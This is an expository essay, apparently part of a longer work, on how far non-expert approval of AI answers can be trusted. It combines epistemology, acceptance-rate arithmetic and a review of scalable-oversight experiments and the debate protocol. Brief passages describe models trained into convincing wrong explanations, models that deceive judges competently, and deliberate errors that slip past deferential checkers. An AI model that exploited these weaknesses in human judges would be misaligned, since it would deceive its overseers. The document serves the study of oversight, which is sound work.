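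Finally, her check is more reliable if the answer wasn't selected for how well it persuades her. Training can cause this selection even when nobody intends to deceive her. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on AI systems that write code, argues that any automatic check only approximates what people want, and that training a model to pass the check widens the gap between the two. Similarly, if a company trains a model on which explanations readers accept, the model may learn to produce wrong explanations that they find convincing. The factors of 8051 don't carry this risk, because any two whole numbers that multiply to 8051 are factors of it, however the system chose them.

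## How certainty depends on the evaluator and on the stakes

A reader can catch any wrong pair of factors by multiplying them. Most checks are weaker, because some wrong answers pass them. The value of an approval therefore depends on which wrong answers the evaluator would have caught. Philosophers reached much the same idea while trying to explain what knowledge is.

### Zebras and painted mules

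In *Other Minds*, Austin (1946) considered a man who says there is a goldfinch in the garden and has to explain how he knows. If he says he can tell by its red head, a friend may fairly object that woodpeckers have red heads too, since he hasn't ruled them out. But the friend can't keep saying the evidence isn't enough without saying what is missing. Austin replied that "enough is enough: it doesn't mean everything". The man must rule out other descriptions of the bird within reason and for present purposes, but normally he doesn't have to show that it isn't stuffed.

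Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, imagined a father who tells his son that the striped animals in a zoo pen are zebras. The father knows what zebras look like and the pen is labeled "Zebras", so most people would agree that he knows what the animals are. But he hasn't asked the staff or looked closely, and mules cleverly disguised by the zoo would look the same to him. Dretske concluded that the father knows the animals are zebras but doesn't know that they aren't disguised mules, even though zebras can't be mules.

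Dretske admitted that this conclusion is counterintuitive. He defended it by arguing that knowing something means knowing it against a limited set of relevant alternatives, which are other things that might have been true in the circumstances. Stine (1976) agreed that a painted mule is not a relevant alternative in an honest zoo, so a visitor does not need to reject it.

Henry's barn, the one real barn in a county of fakes, fits this account. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, argued that Henry knows he is looking at a barn only if he can tell his actual situation from any relevant one in which his belief would be false. Someone could always have put up a fake barn there, but the fakes nearby make that possibility relevant. Henry can't distinguish a fake barn from a real one from the road, so by Goldman's condition he doesn't know he is looking at a barn.

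Goldman also pointed out that people differ in what they can tell apart. Sam, who often confuses the twins Judy and Trudy, does not know that he is looking at Judy even when he happens to be right. The twins' mother can tell them apart because they look quite different to her. Training can improve this ability, and age or illness can weaken it.

Suppose a visitor and a zoologist stand at Dretske's pen, and both correctly believe that the animal is a zebra. The visitor can tell a zebra from a giraffe or a brown horse. The zoologist can also tell it from a painted mule, perhaps by its ears or by the way the stripes continue into the mane. This extra skill matters only if the zoo sometimes paints mules. The visitor would then call either animal a zebra, so only the zoologist's word is much evidence of what is in the pen.

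A wrong answer from an AI system is often hard to tell from a right one. For example, a patient wrongly told that the shadow in his lung is harmless would have trouble recognizing the mistake.

### The chance that an approved answer is correct

The false acceptance rate *f* is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts as correct. Together with the true acceptance rate *s*, it determines how much an approval should raise confidence in an answer.

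Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions of the same kind and gets 800 right. Before anyone checks a particular answer, the chance that it is correct, called the prior chance *p*, is 0.8. A non-expert approves 90 percent of the correct answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, or 720 correct answers and 120 wrong ones. About 86 percent of the 840 answers she approves are correct. An expert also approves 90 percent of the correct answers but only 10 percent of the wrong ones, or 720 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. About 97 percent of the 740 answers he approves are correct.

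The same calculation works for any rates. The share of all answers that are correct and approved is *ps*, and the share that are wrong and approved is (1 − *p*)*f*. So the chance that an approved answer is correct is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table adds a harder set of questions, on which the system gets 300 of 1,000 answers right. All these figures are illustrative, and real error rates vary with the task and the evaluator.

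| Prior chance (p) | Evaluator | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Chance that an approved answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Non-expert (s = 0.9, f = 0.6) | 720 | 120 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | Expert (s = 0.9, f = 0.1) | 720 | 20 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | Non-expert (s = 0.9, f = 0.6) | 270 | 420 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | Expert (s = 0.9, f = 0.1) | 270 | 70 | 0.79 |

On the harder questions, most of the answers the non-expert approves are wrong, although she recognises correct answers as often as the expert does. The prior chance that an answer is correct matters so much that her approval of an answer from the easier set (0.86) gives more certainty than the expert's approval of one from the harder set (0.79). For the same reason, a proof of a famous open problem should be trusted less than a routine calculation, even if the same expert approved both.

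If *f* equals *s*, approval gives no evidence that an answer is correct, because the formula becomes *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*s*), which simplifies to *p*. An evaluator who tosses a coin is one example, because she approves half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. The same could be true of a careful reader who spends an hour on each answer, if nothing she looks at differs between the correct answers and the wrong ones.

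The reliability of a rejection also depends on the evaluator. On the easier questions, the non-expert rejects 80 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so an answer she rejects is as likely to be right as wrong. The expert rejects 80 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so about 31 percent of the answers he rejects are correct.

The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An approval multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*:

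odds after approval = p / (1 − p) × s / f

When *p* is 0.8, the odds before the check are 4. The non-expert's approval multiplies them by 1.5, to 6, and the expert's multiplies them by 9, to 36.

On the harder questions, the odds that an answer is correct start at 3/7. For an approval to raise them to 36, *s*/*f* would have to be 84. An evaluator who approves 90 percent of correct answers could then approve only about 1 percent of wrong ones. That is very hard for a human reader, especially in a long argument, where mistakes are easier to miss. This is one reason to want a formal check when most attempts at a problem fail.

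If several non-experts replaced the expert and their mistakes were independent, each approval would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by 1.5, and six approvals would raise them from 4 to about 46. But all six would approve a correct answer only 53 percent of the time, so requiring all six approvals would reject nearly half of the correct answers. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If the same smooth explanation misleads all of them, six approvals provide little more evidence than one.

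People have to estimate *p* and *f* from past results, and the estimates can go out of date. A new AI model that makes fewer but subtler mistakes could raise both. If *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the expert's *f* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the odds after his approval fall from 36 to 27, even though the system has improved.

### When an approval is enough to act on

Whether odds of 6 are good enough depends on what someone wants to do with the answer. Fantl and McGrath's *Pragmatic Encroachment* quotes the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that how sure a scientist must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. We can calculate the odds someone needs from what they would gain by acting on a right answer and lose by acting on a wrong one.

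Let *G* be the gain from relying on the answer if it is right and *L* the loss from relying on it if it is wrong, both compared with what the person would otherwise do. If *P* is the chance that the answer is right, relying on it pays on average when *PG* is greater than (1 − *P*)*L*. Rearranging gives:

P / (1 − P) > L / G

So the odds of being right must exceed the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one.

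Suppose an AI system tells a woman that she can safely machine-wash a wool coat that has no care label. If the system is right, she saves the $20 that dry cleaning would cost. If it is wrong, she ruins the coat and ends up $400 worse off overall. The loss is 20 times the gain, so she should wash the coat only if the odds that the system is right are above 20. With the rates for the easier questions, her own approval gives odds of 6, which is too low. Approval from a tailor with the expert's error rates gives odds of 36, which is high enough.

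But the tailor may charge for his check. In 100 such questions, he would approve 72 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. Acting on his approvals would save 72 × $20 = $1,440 and lose 2 × $400 = $800, for a net gain of $640. Without him, she would do best to dry-clean every coat, which gains nothing. His check is therefore worth up to $6.40 per coat. If he charges $10, she should ignore the AI system's answer and pay for the dry cleaning.

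If the odds that an answer is right after the present check are no higher than the loss from relying on a wrong answer divided by the gain from relying on a right one, nobody should rely on the answer without a stronger check. The stronger check is worthwhile only if it adds more on average than it takes in time and money. Otherwise, it is sensible to do without the answer.

A stronger check can also be worthwhile when the current one is good enough to act on. If the woman would lose only $60 on a cheaper coat, the loss is three times the gain, so her own odds of 6 are sufficient. Over 100 such coats, she would make $720 by acting on her own approvals and $1,320 by acting on the tailor's, so she should pay for his opinion if he charges less than $6 per coat.

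If ruining the shirt would cost her only $5, his opinion is worth nothing to her because it can't change her decision. Even after he rejects an answer, the odds that it is right are 80 to 180, or about 0.44, and she needs odds of only 0.25 to wash the shirt.

At the other extreme, a forager asks an AI system whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If the answer is right, she saves the price of a box of mushrooms, and if it is wrong, she may die. Odds of 36 to 1 are far too low for this decision, so she should buy mushrooms from a shop unless a much stronger check is available.

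The rule compares averages, which suits a person who makes many small decisions. It is less suitable for a loss she could never recover from, where she may reasonably demand higher odds. The calculation should also include losses to other people. For example, a company that publishes AI medical advice might save money by using a weak check while its readers suffer most of the harm from mistakes.

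### Do the stakes change what a person knows?

Philosophers have debated for decades whether high stakes can take away a person's knowledge or only give them a reason to check further. Much of the debate concerns two stories that Keith DeRose published in 1992, which Fantl and McGrath reproduce.

Keith and his wife plan to deposit their pay on a Friday afternoon, but the queues at the bank are long. Not much depends on when they deposit it, so he suggests coming back on Saturday. His wife says that many banks close on Saturdays, and he replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago.

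In the other story, Keith and his wife have just written a large and important cheque, which will bounce unless they deposit their pay before Monday. She reminds him that banks change their hours and asks whether he knows that this one will be open. Keith is as confident as before, but he says he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure.

Both of Keith's replies seem right, although his evidence is the same in both stories. By the rule above, he should go in when the cheque might bounce, because a mistake would then do more harm and he is no more likely to be right. The dispute is about whether he still knows that the bank will be open.

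DeRose thinks the stakes affect what Keith means by "know". When a mistake would be serious, Keith uses the word for a more demanding standard, so he can truly say that he knows when the stakes are low and that he doesn't when they are high. Jason Stanley thinks the word keeps its meaning, and that Keith doesn't know in the second case because the stakes are higher. Stanley also takes a person's evidence to be everything he knows, so Keith has less evidence when the stakes are high, and it is less probable for him that the bank will be open.

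Fantl and McGrath agree with Stanley that stakes can affect knowledge, but they deny that stakes change the probability. If someone offers you a large bet that a die will land on six, the offer doesn't make a six any less likely. This seems right, and in the calculations above, the stakes likewise change only the odds a person needs.

Their main argument starts from the idea that someone who knows which option will turn out best should take it. If Keith still knew that the bank would be open on Saturday, he would know that waiting would turn out best, so he should wait. But he clearly shouldn't wait with the cheque about to bounce. So he doesn't know that the bank will be open, even though he did know on the same evidence when little was at stake. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that knowledge requires complete certainty and Keith never had it, but then people would know very little.

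Fantl and McGrath acknowledge that views like theirs have odd consequences. For example, a man who only remembers an earlier visit to the bank might know that it will be open, while a woman who has phoned the bank does not, just because she has more to lose.

In *Interests*, Weatherson (2024) believes that most philosophers writing about such cases hold that Keith still knows but should check anyway. Weatherson argues against this view with a deliberately absurd bet. A man who has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415 is offered a bet on the date. If he accepts and the date is right, a baby somewhere enjoys one second of joy. If he accepts and the date is wrong, all of humanity suffers forever. If he is sensible, he will refuse. On the majority view he would still know the date, so to explain his refusal he would have to say that the battle took place in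 1415 but might not have, which sounds like a contradiction. Defenders of the majority view can reply that the sentence is acceptable here, or that knowing something doesn't always entitle a person to assert it, but Weatherson finds neither reply attractive.

Weatherson's preferred example involves only $50. Anisa, who has read the same book, can win the money by choosing one of two sentences and saying correctly whether it is true. One is "Two plus two equals four" and the other gives the date of Agincourt. She chooses the date and wins, but her choice is irrational because the sum is safer and pays the same. By the rule above, no odds short of certainty would justify choosing the date, since it gains her nothing if she is right and loses her $50 if she is wrong. On Weatherson's view, she knew the date while reading at home but doesn't know it during the game. In *Knowledge* (2024), Weatherson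 therefore ties the loss of knowledge to long odds instead of high stakes, and says it often happens when checking before acting would be trivial.

Others doubt that the examples reveal anything about knowledge. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues against the view that stakes affect knowledge, a view whose defence centres on a supposed link between knowledge and practical reasoning. Nagel, in *Knowledge Ascriptions and the Psychological Consequences of Changing Stakes*, offers a psychological explanation. Stakes influence how readily people settle on a belief and how accurately they think, so it is a mistake to assume that someone with a lot to lose has the same state of mind as someone with little to lose. DeRose stipulates that Keith stays equally confident, but readers may not imagine him that way.

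Schaffer and Knobe (2012) point out in *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* that DeRose's argument about the word "know" relies on testable claims about what "almost everyone" would accept. Buckwalter (2010) tested versions of the bank cases in *Knowledge Isn't Closed on Saturday* and did not find the pattern DeRose expected. Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) describe the experimental evidence as conflicting and note that earlier studies compared only "low" stakes with "high" ones, although stakes are a matter of degree.

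This dispute matters little when someone is deciding whether to rely on an AI answer, since most of these philosophers would agree that Keith should go into the bank and check. It matters more when one person certifies an answer for others. A chemist who has checked an AI system's instructions for a classroom demonstration may say that she knows they are correct, and for her purposes that may be true. A factory manager who wants to follow them on a much larger scale could lose far more from a mistake. He needs to know how she checked them and how often such a check misses an error, so that he can weigh that risk against what he could lose.

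## Experiments in which non-experts judge AI answers

Researchers have begun to measure how often non-experts miss errors when they judge AI answers. This work builds on tests of what non-experts can answer for themselves.

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that were meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine. Specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65 percent right. Equally educated people from other fields got 34 percent right, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25 percent. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored 39 percent. By 2026 the developers of the best models reported scores above 90 percent on a difficult subset of the questions.

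These questions were hard for non-experts, and models now answer them better than specialists did. But Rein's non-experts had to find the answers themselves. Someone who can't find an answer may still be able to judge one, so we need a different experiment to test how well non-experts judge answers they are given.

### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practising alignment on models that already knew more than some of their users. Her example was GPT-3, an early language model trained on a vast amount of text about illness. It could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. The challenge was to find a way for people who aren't doctors to get its best advice and know that they had got it.

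In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who then grade the result. With a more advanced system, everyone may be in the participants' position, with no experts able to grade the result.

A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that this would lead to much. He gave the example of a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and whose lawyer doesn't know exactly what she wants. He argued that people have had this problem for centuries and still have no good solution. That is a fair reason to expect slow progress, though experimenters can check non-experts' judgments against known correct answers, which business owners seldom have for their contracts.

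Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. (Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are.) The questions were multiple-choice, so an answer key could replace the experts. Some came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and the others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story. They could chat freely with the model, and they answered a separate set of questions without it.

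| Test | Person alone | Model alone (best result) | Person with model | Experts (earlier estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

People chatting with an unreliable model did better than either the model or the people alone. On the exam questions, participants found it useful to ask for particular facts before asking for the answer, and to restart the chat to see whether the model gave the same reply. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the text. Such a quotation provides some evidence for the answer, and a reader can find it in seconds even if she hasn't read the story.

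The experiment had only five participants per task, and the researchers left one of them out of each set of results because that person beat the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do if the answer were unknown. Participants became more confident as well as more accurate, with confidence on MMLU rising from 54 to 80 percent. When their combined vote on an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that chatting with the model was not a safe enough check when a lot is at stake.

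### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined Bowman's data and found reason to doubt that questioning the model had helped much on the exam questions. Participants who got the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who got a wrong one had sent 5.6. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 versus 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

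The pattern alone doesn't prove this, since people may have sent more messages when a question was harder. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the gain. Suppose a participant either knows an answer or guesses among the four options. To get 57 out of 100 on her own, she would have to know about 43 answers and guess 14 of the other 57 correctly. Without special prompting, Bowman's model also got 57 percent right, so if she took its answers to those 57 questions instead of guessing, she would get about 33 of them right and score 76, close to the real participants' 75.

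This assumes that the model does as well on the questions she doesn't know as on the others. It probably does worse, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, so some of the gain may have come from good judgement. The explanation also fits QuALITY less well, because the number of messages made no clear difference to accuracy there, and participants could check the model's responses against the story.

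Still, a person can use this strategy without being able to notice when the model is wrong. It works because the person knows some things the model doesn't, and this advantage shrinks as models improve. In the same calculation, a model that got 95 percent right would bring her score to 97, so she would add 2 points to the model's score instead of 19. If the model already knew everything she knew, she would add nothing.

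### Two experiments without an overall gain

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two options each. They could chat with GPT-3.5 but not look anything up. The model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

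Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This was meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Participants got 55 percent right before the chat and 71 percent after it, while the model alone got 75 percent. Those who had read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, which was not a reliable difference. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

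The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had first chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant noticed that the model contradicted itself, or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. Most of the rest were slips or lucky guesses.

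Participants in this experiment typically spent only seven minutes per question, and without outside sources they had little to check a legal claim against. The second experiment gave participants more time and access to the web. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first opinion, read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

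One question asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. They differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" and "scream" respectively. The list included looking up both words, which was sensible. It also included checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which couldn't help participants choose because it was the same in both options.

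The lists did not help overall. Participants who had them got 73 percent right, and those without them got 74 percent. Specialists in law and medicine and a Lojban expert vetted the material and thought only about 40 percent of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert. A separate group of ten people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73 percent. Skill varied widely within this group: two people did better than all 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did little better than chance.

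Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but confidence in wrong answers should have fallen. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any claim in an answer made participants surer of its conclusion. For example, someone who looked up the Lojban for "At the funeral, I" and found that GPT-4 had it right might trust the rest a little more, although she had learned nothing about *klaku* or *krixa*.

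These results apply only to two simple methods, two-option questions and models that are now old. Participants may also have varied in effort. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". A better list of points to look up might well have helped.

### Why deferring to the model is hard to beat

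The participants in the first experiment would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the model's original answer. They spent half an hour questioning it and scored 71 percent. Recchia and colleagues argue that any method of oversight should have to beat simple deference. Otherwise, the people using it add nothing to the accuracy of the final answers.

With two options, a person who rejects the model's answer chooses the other one. She gains a correct answer each time she rejects a wrong one, and loses a correct answer each time she rejects a right one. If the model is right with probability *p*, and *s* and *f* are her acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, she beats deference only when (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) is greater than *p*(1 − *s*). Rearranging gives:

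(1 − f) / (1 − s) > p / (1 − p)

If the model is right 75 percent of the time, the judge must be more than 3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. She must be more than 19 times as likely if the model is right 95 percent of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99 percent of the time.

The model gave each of the 192 participants one wrong answer, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer instead, so the participants accepted about 63 percent of its wrong answers. Their overall score implies that they also accepted about 473 of its 576 right answers, or 82 percent. They therefore rejected wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones (38 percent against 18 percent). Because the model gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, they needed to reject wrong answers at three times the rate to match its accuracy. By this estimate, they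 overruled about 175 answers, of which 103 had been right.

At those rates, the same people would have improved the results of any model that was right less than about 68 percent of the time, and worsened the results of any more accurate model. The task is even harder with more than two options, because a person who correctly rejects an answer must then find the right one.

The remaining errors of better models are also harder to catch. Many of the successful participants had caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself. A model that held a consistent but mistaken view, or that deceived them competently, would not give them that clue.

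Earlier experiments often compared oversight methods with a weaker alternative. In several tests of debate, researchers compared debate with a single AI adviser told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Anyone who always believed this adviser would be right only half the time. A real model usually argues for the answer it rates as most likely, so believing it works much better. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a modern leading model that argued for the answer it rated as most likely.

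Hiding the model's answer may not solve the problem either, because people can often guess it. Someone checking whether a powerful AI system shares its developers' goals will know its answer in advance. If the system has been right about most other things, she may be inclined to believe that answer from the start.

Deference is still not a good form of oversight, since it lets through even the mistakes that a model makes on purpose. A person who scores below the model can still be useful if she is allowed to leave a question unanswered. In the first experiment, about 80 percent of the answers that participants accepted were right, compared with 75 percent of all the model's answers. That raises the odds of a right answer from 3 to 1 to about 3.9 to 1, which is a small improvement for seven minutes of questioning but could matter if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

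### How often people accept wrong answers

Participants in Recchia's first experiment accepted most of the model's wrong answers, but people can also hold too firmly to their own judgments. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions in *Beyond AI advice*. People had judged skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, news headlines, online reviews and other material, with and without an AI system's verdict. Some were specialists, such as dermatologists, and some had no training.

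When the AI system disagreed with a person's judgement, the person switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if the answer was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong. The system was right in about 62 percent of these disagreements. By the formula for approvals, about 73 percent of the answers people switched to were therefore right. The table compares these estimates with those from Recchia's first experiment. All of them are approximate because they come from rounded or pooled figures.

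| | Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Berger and colleagues, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers that were right | 75% | 62% |
| Right AI answers that people accepted (s) | 82% | 34% |
| Wrong AI answers that people accepted (f) | 63% | 20% |
| Accepted AI answers that were right | 80% | 73% |
| Final answers that were right | 71% | 52% |

In both cases, people would have done better by always agreeing with the AI system. Recchia's participants accepted too many wrong answers, while the people in Berger's datasets rejected too many right ones. One likely reason is that Recchia's participants knew they were close to guessing, while many people in Berger's datasets had some skill at the task and trusted that skill.

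Berger and colleagues recommend having a person and the AI system judge each case separately, and having a second person decide when the two disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI system's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. In the pooled figures, the second person settled about 62 percent of disagreements correctly, again no better than always siding with the AI system.

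Most patients have no medical training, which makes them easier for an AI system to sway, according to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on using AI for self-diagnosis.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what people do when they have almost no basis for an answer. They asked more than 3,000 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that an AI model would nearly always get wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the AI model.

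In a later experiment, access to the AI model cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Paying participants 10 cents for each right answer and charging them the same for each wrong one made them ask the model a little less often. It also raised the share of correct answers to 17 percent, still well below the 33 percent that people without AI achieved under the same payment scheme. The researchers chose questions that the model would fail, so the loss of accuracy is not evidence about AI advice in general. But people who had been willing to admit ignorance mostly stopped doing so once a wrong answer was available.

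People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out how its advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. On the first four questions, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. They then measured how often the assistant persuaded the participant on the fifth question, where it argued for either the right or the wrong answer.

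When participants saw the correct answer after each question, assistants that had been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for assistants that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent respectively, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of assistant were equally persuasive. These figures depend on the assistant's past record, so they are not *s* and *f*. They are consistent with Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs prompt feedback to become reliable.

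Jones and colleagues also compared how persuasive the assistants were when they argued for true and for false answers. The assistants were more persuasive when arguing for true answers only if participants had already been confident in their own answers. Unsure participants, who had the most reason to ask, found the assistants about as convincing when wrong as when right, so their agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct.

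## Whether AI assistance extends what a non-expert can judge

Recchia and colleagues gave people opposing arguments or lists of points to look up, but neither kind of help made them more accurate overall. Other kinds of help leave a person less to judge. The person may only have to decide whether one criticism is fair, whether one disputed step is correct, or whether a question belongs to their own field.

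### Criticism from a second model

A critic is a model used to find faults in another model's answer. Suppose an AI summary of a drug trial lists 400 patients, and a critic flags the number because page 3 of the trial report lists 240. A reader who would never have compared every figure with the report can check this one in seconds.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries of longer texts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw the criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than they had found unaided. But anyone who can read the text can check a summary of it, so the result may not apply to subjects that take years to learn.

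*FindTheFlaws* is a collection of correct and flawed solutions to hard questions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and the invented language Lojban. Experts marked what was wrong with the flawed ones, so researchers can test whether a critic has found the real error or has only guessed that there is one. Recchia and colleagues also tested other experts on parts of the collection, and their results give measured values of *s* and *f* for people who know the subject:

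| Material | Evaluator | Correct items approved (s) | Flawed items approved (f) | Flawed items where the evaluator named the right error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 92% | 56% | 34% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | One lawyer | 96% | 18% | 59% |
| Sentences in surgical arguments | Majority of three clinicians | 92% | 10% | 85% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban | One expert | 99% | 13% | 87% |

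The clinician in the first row approved 57 of 62 right answers and 89 of 160 wrong ones, so only 39 percent of the approved answers were right. The researchers deliberately picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, so this figure is lower than it would be in ordinary use. Still, the wrong answers were approved even though clinicians could search the web and typically spent about half an hour on each question.

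Nearly all the models in the study, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did better than the clinician on the exam answers, but every model did much worse than the expert on Lojban. A model's critiques might therefore have helped even a doctor with the exam questions, but those given to a beginner in Lojban would have missed errors an expert would see.

A critic can also be right that something is wrong but misidentify the error. GPT-4o was nearly as good as the best models at recognising flawed science solutions, but clearly worse at identifying the error. In another part of the collection, GPT-4 explained why 648 programs did or didn't work. Its verdict was right every time, but programmers found problems in 323 of the explanations. Someone who finds a mistake in such an explanation may dismiss a correct warning.

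In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how much a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, *f* was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than when judges heard only the stronger model defend its answer, and the judges rejected hardly any more correct answers. A single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

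In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had given its opinion, which they treated as testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and people may behave differently from model judges. But Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who work on AI assistance for human raters, warn that people may rely on an assistant too much or too little.

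The main objection to using AI criticism to help non-experts is that critics sometimes invent faults, so somebody has to judge the criticism. If a critic tells a patient that the shadow in his lung has an irregular edge, which may mean a tumour, he now has two opinions about the scan but can't read it to check either one.

### Two debaters and a judge

Another model could answer the critic, and the critic could reply. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this kind of exchange as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems propose answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave more information that was true and useful, and that system wins while the other loses.

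In their example, a man asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the man's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the fast passport service takes only two weeks. The man might have changed his mind at every step, but he ends up with a single fact he can look up. The debaters never list all the points for and against each place, because each picks the one reply most likely to win.

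Debate depends on the claim that telling a lie is harder than refuting one, which Irving and colleagues say researchers have to test in each setting. In an idealised mathematical version of the game, they could show exactly how far debate extends the range of questions a judge can decide.

Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to count. Alice has to split the range into two halves and give a count for each. Her counts must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. They repeat this until a single number is left:

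| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins. This took six splits, and a range of a trillion numbers would take only about 40. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no wrong half to point to.

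Questions like this one belong to PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The computer may take any amount of time. For example, counting the primes in a huge range by testing every number could take longer than the age of the universe, but it needs little memory because the computer only has to keep a running total.

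A certificate lets the judge settle questions in NP, because Alice makes one statement and the judge checks it. If Bob may reply, the question becomes whether Alice can say something that survives every possible reply, and each further round of debate adds another layer. A computer could settle this by trying all the possible exchanges in turn, reusing the same memory, so these questions are in PSPACE. Conversely, a known theorem shows that every question in PSPACE can take this form. Irving and colleagues concluded that a judge limited to quick checks could decide any question in PSPACE, as long as both debaters played perfectly.

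The judge could skip most of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 paper, shows that the number of places in the transcript the judge must inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of places.

### Errors that neither debater can find

Perfect play is demanding. In the counting game, Bob has to know which half contains the false prime, so he must be able to count primes himself. The theorem meets this requirement by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

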